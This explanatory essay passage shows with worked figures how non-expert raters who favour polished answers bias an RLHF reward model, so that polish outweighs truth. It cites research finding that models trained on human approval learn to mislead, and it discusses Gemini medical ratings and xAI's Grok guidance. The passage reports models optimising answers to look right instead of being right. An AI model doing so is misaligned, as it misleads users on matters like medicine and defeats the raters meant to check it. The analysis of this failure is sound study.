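The assumption that mistakes are independent made non-experts in the illustration look more reliable as a group than they really are. In practice, a polished but false answer is likely to fool many of them at once.

Suppose that raters compare a true answer with a false one, and that the false one is better written half the time. Non-experts choose the true answer 85 percent of the time when it is better written and 25 percent of the time when the false one is, so on average they are right 55 percent of the time, as before. But now a majority vote of three is still right only about 55 percent of the time, and adding more voters pushes the figure toward 50, because the crowd increasingly picks whichever answer is better written. A panel of one expert and two such non-experts is right 68 percent of the time overall, but only 40 percent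 of the time when the false answer is better written.

A reward model trained on the non-experts' choices would learn the same priorities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, truth would add about 0.3 to an answer's reward and polish about 1.4. The chatbot could then gain more than four times as much reward from polish as from accuracy, so it would learn to give answers that look right to a layperson. Truth would still add some reward, so training wouldn't encourage false answers, but it would do little to correct those that already read well.

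Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can make answers more convincing but barely more correct, even when developers don't intend it. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of a similar effect in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a reward model. It sounded more assertive than a rival model whose answers got the same quality scores, though the two differed in other ways too.

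If Google used the ratings only to compare versions of Gemini, one with better prose and slightly worse medicine might still win.

Google would not have intended any of this, since it had already said publicly that it wanted accurate medical answers. A contractor could follow the skip rule exactly without ever rating a false answer as true. The harm would come later, when somebody averaged her scores and lost her note.

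xAI's "hard yes" on racism against white people is different because the company wrote down the answer it wanted. If tutors followed the instruction and Grok learned to answer that way, the guidance had worked. One way to tell the two kinds of effect apart is to ask what the developer would do on discovering the behavior. xAI would presumably have been satisfied with a flat yes, whereas Google would presumably have treated a reassuring but wrong answer about clarithromycin as a fault and tried to fix it.

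If Google read the contractor's objection, kept ignoring the notes and trained Gemini on the scores, critics could fairly say that it had accepted a foreseeable risk of wrong answers about medicine, but they would need other evidence to say that it intended Gemini to give wrong answers.
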